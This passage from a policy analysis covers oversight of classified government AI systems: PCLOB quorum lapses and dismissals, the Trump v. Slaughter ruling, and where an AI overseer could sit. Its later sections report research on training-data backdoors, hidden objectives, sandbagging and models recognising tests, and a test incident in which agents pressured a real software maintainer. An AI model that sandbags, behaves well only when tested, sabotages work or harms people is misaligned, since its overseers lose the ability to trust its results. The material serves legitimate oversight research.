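| Total | | | 104 | 46% |

If the count starts in August 2012, when the first members under the new law took office, the share falls to 29%.

The 2007 law required the president and the Senate to appoint the board's new members "in a timely manner", according to Counsel Stack's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, but they took four and a half years. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) attributes the delay to a lack of cooperation between the parties under both Bush and Obama. Even then, the board had no chair until May 2013. Sharon Bradford Franklin, its first executive director and later its chair, told the news site The Record that the board at the time barely had a website or working email and "had almost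 no staff".

By March 2017 the board was down to one part-time member and about eight staff. The 2021 lapse in its quorum was shorter but equally easy to foresee. Adam Klein, the chair, left about two and a half years before his term ended, and Jane Nitze left about a year and a half before hers.

The dismissals of 2025 were different because the board had enough members willing to stay to keep a quorum. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reports that on 21 January the White House told Felten and Travis LeBlanc to resign within two days or be dismissed. Both refused. Franklin, the third Democrat, was due to leave that month anyway, and The Record reported that Felten could have stayed for up to a year after his term ended. Without the dismissals, the board would have kept a bare quorum of three until January 2026,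 then lost it unless someone new had joined.

In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to treat Felten and LeBlanc as members, but by September the board was again reporting that it had no quorum. The appeal was still open in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the dismissed members. A victory would no longer restore the quorum, because Felten's extra year would have ended in January 2026. Only LeBlanc could return, giving the board two members at most.

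### What a smaller board may do

In October 2024, three months before the dismissals, the board adopted rules for operating without a quorum, a state it calls "sub-quorum". PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) creates these differences.

| Action | Three or more members | One or two members | No members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an oversight project | Yes | No | No |
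| Collect evidence for an existing project | Yes | Yes, but staff cannot appeal to the agency's head | Staff may continue, but cannot report the results |
| Publish a report or advice in the board's name | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a staff report | Yes | Only on a project that a board with a quorum opened, and only if every remaining member agrees | No |
| Request a subpoena | Yes | No | No |
| Hire staff | Yes | Yes, if every remaining member agrees | No, though staff from other agencies can come on loan |
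| Brief Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beth Williams, the remaining Republican member, saw these rules as a major improvement. She told a conference in February 2025 that the board was in "a stronger position than ever before" to work without a quorum, because its lawyers, analysts and technologists could keep producing public reports. Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025) reports that she also said a one-member board could still request documents, interview officials and advise the president. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that a lone member speaks only in an individual capacity and cannot offer a bipartisan, independent review.

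Useful work could continue, as Williams said, but the rules remove the means of dealing with an agency that resists. Staff can ask for a document, but if the agency refuses, the board's general counsel can take the dispute to the agency's lawyers and no higher. The ban on new projects matters even more for AI, because the government may start using a system after the board loses its quorum. Smaller decisions also have to wait. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the board does not use the kinds of AI that federal policy covers, and will reconsider once it has a quorum.

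### Reports with and without a quorum

In 2014, its first full year with a chair, the board completed two large reports, one on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and the FISC, and the other on Section 702. It returned to Section 702 in 2023, when all five seats were filled, and the members split. The three Democrats, who belonged to President Biden's party, wanted the FISC to approve searches for information about Americans, and the two Republicans, including Williams, disagreed. According to The Record, the findings complicated the Biden administration's campaign to renew the law.

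Until the new rules, the board produced much less when it lacked a quorum. During the 2017–18 lapse it could not issue the reports it owes Congress every six months, and PCLOB's *Semi-Annual Reports* shows that one later document covered 27 months. Since January 2025, staff have published several substantial reports. One found that intelligence agencies had properly implemented new privacy safeguards for foreigners, according to MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies*.

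Another was critical of how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. In autumn 2026, staff found that the process lacked rigour and did little to direct resources, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. So a board with one member can publish unwelcome findings. But these findings mostly concerned efficiency, so they are weaker evidence of how the board would handle a civil liberties abuse that embarrassed the White House.

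### The April 2026 report on Section 702

The hardest test came that April, when Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) met the conditions for a staff report because a board with a quorum had opened the project in December 2024, staff needed consent only from Williams, and a footnote disclosed that no quorum had voted on the text. Staff gave a longer, classified version to the White House, the agencies and Congress.

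They concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools and had "robust" privacy protections. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief drew on Section 702 information reported by the NSA. From 2021 to 2024, at least 99.82% of the NSA's targeting and 99.96% of the FBI's followed the rules. In its 2023 report, the board had warned that the programme posed significant risks to privacy (quoted in Tuccille, 2026).

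Staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. Government officials had told them that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment were discouraging agents from searching, and staff warned that agents could miss threats as a result. Staff also suggested that the vetting of foreign travellers might fall short of what Congress wanted.

Critics attacked the report's standing as well as its conclusions. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said nobody should take the report seriously, because Congress had designed the board to be independent and multi-member and it was neither. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", and the Cato Institute (2026) described it as a solo publication by Beth Williams. A PCLOB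 spokesperson replied that the board was producing professional staff reports under rules that a full quorum had adopted.

Both sides have a point. The rules did permit the report, and much of its evidence does not depend on trusting Williams. Staff cited the Justice Department's inspector general, who found in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be misusing searches widely. The FISC had reached a similar view. Senator Ron Wyden exaggerated a warning about missed searches when he complained that the report told Trump to do "more warrantless spying on Americans."

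The report's emphasis is harder to defend. Staff highlighted the steep fall in FBI searches for Americans since 2023. But the number rose 34% in 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413, and searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians, journalists and religious groups rose from 227 to 839. The report includes the figures on sensitive searches, and there may be a good reason for the increase. In 2023 a member who doubted that could have written separately, but in 2026 there was no other member to do so. Williams had also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the programme, so readers had reason to want a second opinion.

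Press coverage also omitted the label. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the findings to "an independent and bipartisan agency". A footnote is too weak a warning because legislators will mostly learn about a report through headlines. The cover and the press release should both state how many members approved the report and which parties they belong to.

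### The last member's term

The Senate confirmed Williams for a term that ended on 29 January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2022). Members may stay for up to a year after their term ends, or until a successor takes office if that is sooner, so she must leave by 29 January 2027 unless the president and the Senate reappoint her. As of late November 2026, PCLOB's press page listed no nomination or new member.

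If Williams leaves without a successor, the board will have no members for the first time since 2012, and staff will no longer be able to publish oversight reports. Before leaving, she would choose an acting director, who could manage the office and buy services worth less than $500,000 but could not speak for the agency on its mission. If she were reappointed, staff could still publish reports, but the board would need two more members for a quorum.

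### The data agreement with Europe

The lapse also affects the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from the European Union to participating American firms. The framework relies on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022. The order limits what intelligence agencies may do with foreigners' data and gives Europeans a way to complain. In it, Biden also asked the PCLOB to check how these safeguards work.

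A coalition of advocacy groups warned in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) that weakening the board made the agreement more likely to fail in a European court. The agreement has survived so far. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge from the French legislator Philippe Latombe, who appealed. But the court judged the agreement on the facts of July 2023, when the PCLOB had five members. Williams met the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role. The staff report on the order gives European officials some evidence that the agencies are following it, though a court may want more if it cares who did the checking.

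A quorum does not guarantee that a data-transfer agreement will survive in court. The EU's highest court struck down the previous agreement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, when every PCLOB seat was filled. European pressure may still help fill seats. The Senate restored the quorum in October 2018, just before an EU review of Privacy Shield, although the timing alone does not prove that the review was the cause.

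### Keeping a board able to act

The simplest remedy is to let members stay longer after their terms end. Before December 2022, a member whose term had ended could stay only 60 days while Congress was in session, unless the president had nominated a successor. Aditya Bamzai's term ended on 29 January 2020, and he was able to stay until 3 January 2021. The newer rule lets members stay a full year whether or not there is a nominee. It would not have prevented the 2021 lapse, because Klein and Nitze chose to leave, and it offers little protection against a president who dismisses members.

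An unlimited holdover would cover longer delays but would also let the president play favourites. If the terms of a friendly member and a critic ended on the same day, the president could nominate a successor to the critic and leave the friendly member in place for years, without asking the Senate to confirm anyone to that seat. The one-year limit prevents this, but it also sets a fixed date on which the last member has to leave.

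Another remedy would fill empty seats automatically. The federal law on temporary appointments does not apply to the PCLOB, so a president cannot use it to name acting members. If a new law had filled each seat after 90 days, the three seats that fell vacant in January 2025 would have had acting members by the end of April. But if the president could choose anyone, he could replace three critics with three allies in three months without a Senate vote. Congress limited this danger for inspectors general by restricting who may act as one. For a board, the law could require the president to pick former board members from the departing member's party. They would know the work, and many would have held the necessary clearances.

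Congress could also lower the quorum to a majority of the seats that are filled. A full board of five would still need three members, but a single remaining member could act alone. Under that rule, Williams could have issued the April report in the board's name and requested subpoenas alone. The rule would keep the board working, but it would also reward a president for emptying seats. In all three lapses since 2012, the remaining members came from the president's party, except for a few days before the January 2017 inauguration, so the rule would have given one party the board's full powers each time. In a court filing publicised by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025), members of Congress argued that a president who can dismiss members at will can take the board below its quorum.

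Even the present quorum allows one-party control. If Trump appointed two more Republicans and nobody else, the board would have three members, enough to act without exceeding the limit for one party. The limit stops a president from filling all five seats with allies but does not require him to fill the other two. The Postal Service's board has a similar limit, and Heckman and Wagner (2026), in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards*, reported in July that the administration had so far sent the Senate only Republican nominees. A president can also leave a board with no members, as Trump did at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, according to Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*.

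An AI oversight board could require at least one vote from outside the president's party before it publishes a finding in its own name. But if a board has three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, the two could resign to block a report that embarrassed their side. The rule should therefore cover the board's formal conclusions but not its access to evidence. The remaining three could then keep requesting documents and tests and, after a fixed delay, publish their findings as the view of one party's members.

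The remedy the PCLOB tried was to delegate authority to staff in advance, which requires only a vote while the board still has a quorum. Its main weakness is that it may not cover new systems. If a board loses its quorum in January and an agency starts using a new targeting model in March, staff cannot open an inquiry because no existing project covers the model. The board could have avoided this by opening a standing project before the lapse, covering all classified AI systems within its remit, including future ones.

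Staff also need a way to report when the only remaining member objects. They could send a finished report to Congress after 60 days, with the member's objections attached. The same rule should let them report when no members remain, because otherwise a president who disliked the staff's work could block it by dismissing the last member.

This would make the choice of staff matter more, and a lone member can approve every hire. In an office of 20 that loses five people a year, one member could choose half the staff within two years. Temporary contracts that end soon after a quorum returns would keep the office running without letting that member shape it for the next decade.

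## Who can dismiss the overseers, and where to place them

Better quorum rules can keep a board working after it loses members, but they do not stop a president from dismissing members. Since June 2026, presidents have had much more freedom to dismiss them. An overseer's protection from dismissal now depends largely on its powers and the branch of government it belongs to.

Dismissing overseers harms the public more when the work they oversee is secret. If a president dismissed the officials who check toys, parents and doctors would still notice dangerous ones. But no outsider can count how often a classified model mistakes a farmer for a fighter, so the counting stops when the overseer is dismissed. Even judges rely on overseers' reports. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York ruled on Section 702 surveillance while many of the procedures were still highly classified, and it took its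 description of the programme largely from a PCLOB report. Judge Reggie Walton, formerly of the FISC, lists this and four similar cases in a 2025 opinion published by the Clearinghouse.

A dismissal can also end an inquiry before it is finished. Early in President Trump's second term, his administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon hack of telecommunications companies, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*. The companies and private security firms could still study parts of that hack, which nobody could do for a classified AI system.

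### The Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection laws. A 1914 law gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on dismissal was unconstitutional.

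Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the clause of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to one president. Presidents need officials to help them carry out the laws. Because those officials use the president's power, they must answer to him, and Roberts held that they do so only if he can dismiss them at will. He also relied on the first Congress, which treated the president as already having the power to remove the heads of the executive departments when it created those departments in 1789. The Supreme Court agreed with that view in *Myers* (1926).

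A later precedent, *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), had upheld the FTC's protection because the court saw the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, all of which is executive. He overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision, except its observation that a body with "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule.

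That exception matters most for an overseer. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue lawbreakers from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two liberal justices, objected that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress and presidents had long settled the matter between them. She accepted that officials should be accountable to the president, but thought stable and impartial government also mattered. She pointed out that a president can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can eventually leave a commission with only its chair. The PCLOB had already shrunk to one member by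 then.

On the same day, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Roberts said that the bank follows a distinct tradition going back to the first national banks, which were never under full presidential control. The vote was five to four, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow because the administration lost for failing to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. An overseer of classified AI has no comparable historical precedent, so its designers should not count on this exception.

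The justices left at least two other groups for later cases: judges of specialised courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, and "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official below the president. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* describes a case about the second group, involving two dismissed immigration judges whom a federal employment board had classed as inferior officers removable at will. An AI overseer's senior staff could be in the same position. Even if Congress protected the board's members from dismissal, the president might still be able to dismiss its chief technologist.

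### The case of the dismissed PCLOB members

The law that created the FTC stated when a president could dismiss a commissioner, but the PCLOB's law says nothing about dismissal. Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, whom Trump nominated in 2018 and dismissed in January 2025, therefore had to show both that Congress had limited his power to dismiss them and that the Constitution allowed the limit. They sued on 24 February 2025 and, according to the Clearinghouse, alleged that the "sole purpose" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed.

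Walton heard the case and ruled for them on 21 May. He inferred a limit on dismissals from the law's history. Under the 2004 version, members were to "serve at the pleasure of the President", and the board was under the president's general supervision. The White House then made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, one of which deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programmes, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. In 2007 Congress removed both provisions, moved the board out of the president's office and gave members six-year terms. Walton concluded that Congress had clearly meant to limit dismissals, that this was constitutional as it applied to the two men, and that he could order the government to treat them as members.

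A three-judge appeals panel suspended his order on 1 July. In their order, also in the Clearinghouse's collection, the judges wrote that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit a president's power to dismiss officials. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the PCLOB analyses and advises. The loss of the quorum did not change the panel's decision, because the Supreme Court had recently allowed dismissals at two other agencies despite a similar argument. On 18 July, the full appeals court refused to reconsider the suspension.

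The Justice Department called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had limited the removal of board members in its 2007 rewrite, since the text contains no clear protection (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). Eleven members of Congress replied that allowing dismissal at will would undo the 2007 reforms, which had deliberately put the board outside White House control (MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025)).

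Walton's history is good evidence that Congress wanted to stop the White House from editing the board's reports, but weaker evidence that it wanted to limit dismissals. Congress had been writing such limits into laws since at least 1914, yet in 2007 it deleted the words about serving at the president's pleasure without adding a limit. The government has the better argument about the statute. A law creating an AI overseer should list the permitted grounds for dismissal, because judges are unlikely to infer them.

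At the start of October 2025, the appeals court postponed its 28 October hearing of the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). On 17 November 2026, Birle reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026) that a panel had considered Trump's bid to remove members of "two obscure government boards". One was probably the PCLOB, since James had urged the court to protect it four days earlier. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December. They could decide for the government on the statute alone, without deciding whether Congress may protect an advisory board that it names explicitly.

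### Whether advice is executive power

The argument for protecting an advisory board's members from dismissal is that the board cannot make anyone do anything. The PCLOB's duty to report to Congress and testify when asked also resembles the investigative work that *Buckley* treated as helping the legislature.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the law places the board in the executive branch and requires its members to advise the president as well as Congress. The appeals judges noted that members report only to the president, which makes them "principal officers", whom presidents can generally dismiss at will. A president might also fairly object to taking confidential advice from people he does not trust and giving them access to his most secret files.

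Both descriptions fit the PCLOB because it serves the president as well as Congress. An AI overseer that worked only for Congress would have a much stronger claim to be helping the legislature. It could still send its findings to the president, but the law should not make its members presidential advisers.

Even then, its claim to protection would weaken with each power Congress gave it. Suppose an overseer examines a model that searches drone footage for military vehicles. If it only tells Congress that the model confuses ambulances with army trucks, it has a fair case for protection. If it can also force the company that built the model to hand over test results, it starts to look like an agency enforcing the law against a private party, which Roberts called executive power with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". If it can order the air force to switch the model off, it is overriding commanders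 who answer to the president. Courts would almost certainly call that executive power, and the president could then dismiss the overseer's members as soon as they tried to use it.

Making the overseer a tribunal that decides cases would not clearly solve this. The July 2025 order treated deciding cases as the only function from which judges might infer protection from dismissal. But in December 2025 the same appeals court allowed Trump to dismiss members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, even though their protection was written into law (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025)). Much of these boards' work is deciding cases, but the court held that they use executive power. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Merit Systems member's appeal, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear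 MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. A tribunal that counted as a specialised court might still qualify for protection, but this will remain uncertain until the Supreme Court takes such a case.

### Comparing the three branches

The table lists the main choices. For the legislature, it covers the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and a new office that Congress might create.

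| | Executive branch | Legislative branch | Judiciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The president, with Senate approval for the most senior posts | GAO: the president, with Senate approval, after congressional leaders suggest names. New office: Congress could appoint | The chief justice chooses FISC judges from among sitting federal judges |
| Who can dismiss | The president, at will, if the body uses executive power | Congress | Congress, by impeachment; a FISC term lasts at most seven years |
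| Possible powers | Making rules, ordering changes, suspending systems | Investigating, testing, reporting to Congress | Approving, refusing or setting conditions in matters that a law sends to the court |
| How to enforce access to secrets | An appeal to the agency's head, then to the president | A subpoena, a lawsuit or a cut in funding | Refusing approval until the agency produces the evidence |

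**The executive branch.** An executive overseer can have the widest powers and act fastest. If an agency refuses to hand over a model's error logs, the president can quickly order it to comply. But the president may also be the person who wanted the model in use, and can dismiss the overseer instead. This placement suits routine work, such as setting testing standards and ordering small repairs, because the president has little reason to interfere, but it is much less suitable for an inquiry into a programme the president personally ordered.

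**The legislative branch.** The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, serves a single fifteen-year term. Congress can dismiss the comptroller general by impeachment or, for causes such as neglect of duty, by a joint resolution. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can dismiss may not carry out the laws, so it struck down the comptroller general's role in automatic budget cuts. Congress also cannot avoid this problem by letting a committee switch off an AI system, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the court ruled out "legislative vetoes", which let part of Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law.

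A congressional overseer could therefore find that a targeting model was unsafe but could not stop its use. Only Congress as a whole could stop it, by passing a law or refusing to fund the model. Congress has given the intelligence agencies little scrutiny for the past two years, so even an overseer the president could not dismiss might find that nobody acted on its reports.

The GAO's other weakness is access to records. It can demand them from agencies and sue if they refuse, but it cannot sue over records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It might therefore win access to a model that schedules army repairs but have no legal remedy if an agency refused access to one that sorts intercepted messages. Congress could require that a classified AI system lose its funding if the agency running it withholds records from the GAO for 60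 days. This would use Congress's own power over spending and would not require a judge to decide what is secret.

A new office could be safer from the president than the GAO, because Congress could appoint its head directly, as it does at the Congressional Budget Office. But the majority party in Congress might then dismiss a director who embarrassed a president of the same party. Requiring leaders of both parties to agree to any appointment or dismissal would reduce that risk. The deputy should take over during a vacancy, so that neither party could close the office by refusing to agree on a successor.

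Putting an office inside a congressional institution may not protect its head from being removed by the president. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, yet the Trump administration has been urging an appeals court to let it remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). But the Copyright Office also administers copyright law for the public, which makes it look more like an executive agency, so an AI office that only investigated for Congress would be in a stronger position.

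Federal judges have the strongest protection from dismissal, since they hold office for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment, and they can give binding orders. They have the most access to information when an agency needs their approval, because they can withhold approval until the agency provides any missing test results. But a court can only decide matters that somebody brings before it, and it must apply a legal standard, so it could not open an inquiry into a model that no law required the agency to submit. Judges may also fail to ask for evidence they do not know exists, as happened with the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page.

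A court could reduce this problem by having its own technical inspector. The Constitution allows Congress to let courts appoint inferior officers, and *Slaughter* left uncertain whether a president could dismiss an officer appointed this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An inspector who only tested models for the judges and reported the results to them would be helping the court with its own work, but the government could much more easily describe the inspector as an executive official if the job included ordering agencies to make changes.

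None of the three placements combines strong protection with the power both to investigate freely and to stop a system. Congress can get closer by splitting the work. An office that answers to Congress could investigate, and a court could decide whether an agency may keep using a system. The law would need to let the office send its findings to the court in secret, since under *Buckley* an arm of Congress could not sue the agency to enforce the law. Two bodies would be slower than a single agency and might disagree about what the evidence showed, but a president could not end both the inquiry and the case by dismissing one person.

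### Procedural rules as a substitute

Congress can also make dismissals less useful without forbidding them. The Congressional Research Service suggests two kinds of rule for commissions whose members have lost their protection from dismissal. A quorum rule gives the Senate some leverage, because the Senate can stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. Under a supermajority rule, a party holding three of five seats needs support from the other side. The service warns that either rule could slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

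These rules suit a regulator better than an overseer. A president who dismisses trade commissioners usually wants to change what the commission does, and a quorum rule can prevent that. But if the president only wants to silence an oversight body, dismissing enough members to break the quorum will do it. Requiring a supermajority to publish reports can also silence an overseer. Under a four-vote rule, for example, the PCLOB could not have made its 2023 recommendation on searches for Americans, because two of its five members opposed it.

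For classified AI, the stricter rules should apply to approvals but not to reports. A law could end an agency's authority to use a high-risk system after a year unless four members of a five-seat board vote to renew it. The threshold must stay at four even when seats are vacant. If the law counted only the members still in office, a president could dismiss the objectors and get a unanimous vote from the rest. A president who emptied the board would then lose use of the system when the year ended, while staff could keep investigating and reporting to Congress.

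Requiring four votes would cause serious delays. With two empty seats, the board could not approve even an update that fixed a dangerous fault. The PCLOB has gone long periods without even three members, so a board that needed four votes might be unable to approve anything for years. The law would need an exception for repairs and emergencies, perhaps a 30-day approval by one member or a judge. It should not let the agency renew that approval repeatedly, because the agency could then avoid the four-vote requirement indefinitely.

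Congress may find it hard to add such rules later. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, warned that a president protective of his own authority will veto attempts to take power back, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to recover power it gave away by a simple majority. A bill to oversee AI systems already in use would face the same problem. Congress has more leverage when agencies want something from it, so it would do better to attach the conditions to the bills that fund the systems.

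## Access to the AI system and the staff to examine it

Even an overseer that no president can dismiss will miss most faults in a classified AI system if it sees only what the agency has written about the system.

### What an examiner needs to see

Suppose an agency uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages for its analysts. Each kind of access answers a different question about it.

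| Item | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | That the model exists, and which office runs it | Systems the agency left off the list |
| Documentation | The purpose, the supplier, known weaknesses and the rules for analysts | Whether analysts follow the rules |
| The deployed version | How the model summarises messages that the examiner chooses | How analysts use the summaries |
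| Usage logs | What analysts asked, what the model answered and which version answered | Whether the answer was right, until someone compares it with the message |
| Test results | What the agency knew before it approved the model | Anything the agency did not test |
| Training data | Gaps, such as too few messages in one dialect, and material the agency had no right to use | What the model learned from the data |
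| Model weights | Some hidden behaviour | Usually, why one particular summary is wrong |
| People who act on the outputs | Whether anyone still opens the original message | Errors that users have not noticed |

An examiner may find the most serious problems only by combining several kinds of evidence. For example, the documentation might require analysts to read the original message before acting on a summary. The logs might show that they open one original in eight. An interview might then reveal that each analyst gets 400 summaries a shift, so nobody could follow the rule.

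The deployed version consists of the model and its instructions, tools and safeguards. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California describes two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. It refused some prompts when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene. An examiner who tested only the commercial version could therefore overestimate both how often the version on the secret network refuses prompts and how much its safeguards protect against harm.

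### Querying a model and inspecting its internals

In most audits, the examiner sends the model inputs and studies the outputs. This works well for ordinary errors. If the model makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 test cases, the examiner can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about one in 1,000, provided the test cases resemble real ones.

Querying a model can't rule out a fault that only an unusual input sets off. A model might summarise every test message correctly but fail whenever a message contains a certain phrase. Someone could plant such a trigger. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to do this in models of several sizes. AISI concluded that such attacks may be easier than people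 had believed.

An examiner who inspects a model's internals works with its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and with the activity they produce as the model processes an input. The examiner can train a detector to recognise patterns of activity that accompany deception, or retrain a copy of the model to see what abilities it then shows.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this extra access helps in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team worked without it, and the experiment does not show whether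 the weights or the training data mattered more.

A later contest at AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team built sandbagging models, and another could not reliably tell them apart from honest ones. The sandbaggers imitated weaker models well enough that querying did not expose them. Detectors that read the models' internals looked more promising but were also fragile. Retraining a sandbagger on a single correct example restored its full ability, but this sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

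An overseer should therefore have the right to inspect and retrain a copy of the weights, but should not treat a clean result as proof of safety. The overseer could do this work inside the classified facility, so that the weights, the supplier's most valuable property, never leave it.

### Models that recognise a test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the AI agents in the test had open internet access and that some safety filters were switched off. The agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

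For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI staff replayed the scenario under different conditions. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. An examiner who only asked the model what it would do could have been falsely reassured.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and they more often said they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or they may have become better at recognising tests and behave well only during them. Repeating the same test cannot show which explanation is right. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is also a poor guide, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

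An AI system can learn a lot about its testers from the test environment. In April 2026, AISI described how an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes more realistic test runs, which models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data, but it still lists awareness of testing as a limitation. AISI had also warned in November 2025 that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might not catch this.

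Examiners can use operational records to check whether an improvement in laboratory tests carries over to real use. Suppose the old summarising model made 40 serious errors in 1,000 test messages, and its replacement makes ten. The examiner draws 1,000 real summaries from each model's logs, and cleared linguists compare them with the original messages. If errors in the real summaries also fell from about 40 to about ten, the improvement is probably real. If they fell only from 40 to 38, the laboratory test no longer predicts how the model behaves in use.

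Records can also reveal conduct that nobody thought to test for, such as the data transfers in July. They are only useful if complete, so the agency should store them where neither the model nor the team running it can alter them.

### When an approval expires

According to Lin's ruling, a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into use. An overseer can therefore ask for those test results before the switch and add tests of its own.

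Each replacement needs a review because behaviour can change greatly between releases. In April 2026 AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage and counted how often they actively continued it. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Models in earlier rounds had frequently refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Newer models are not reliably safer, and in September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

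An approval can also go stale while the weights stay the same. The agency may connect the model to a new database, or the people it monitors may adopt new slang. A usable rule would require a fresh review when any of these things happens:

1. The weights change, including through extra training by the agency.
2. The agency changes the instructions, data sources, tools or safeguards in a way that affects what the system can do.
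3. The agency uses the system for a new purpose, or removes a human check on its outputs.
4. Errors in live use exceed the limit in the approval.
5. A year passes.

The size of the review should match the size of the change. For a minor repair, the examiner could rerun a fixed set of tests within days and check the logs a month later. A model from a different supplier would need a full review.

The fourth trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the approval allows one serious error per 100 summaries, and the examiner checks 500 random summaries each month. At that rate, the examiner would expect five errors and could order a review at 11 or more. A model still within its limit would trigger a review by chance in about 1% of months. If the true error rate doubled, the check would have about a 42% chance of catching it in the first month and about an 80% chance within three. Three months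 is too long for a system that helps choose targets, so the examiner would have to check more summaries or accept more false alarms.

### The people who would do the work

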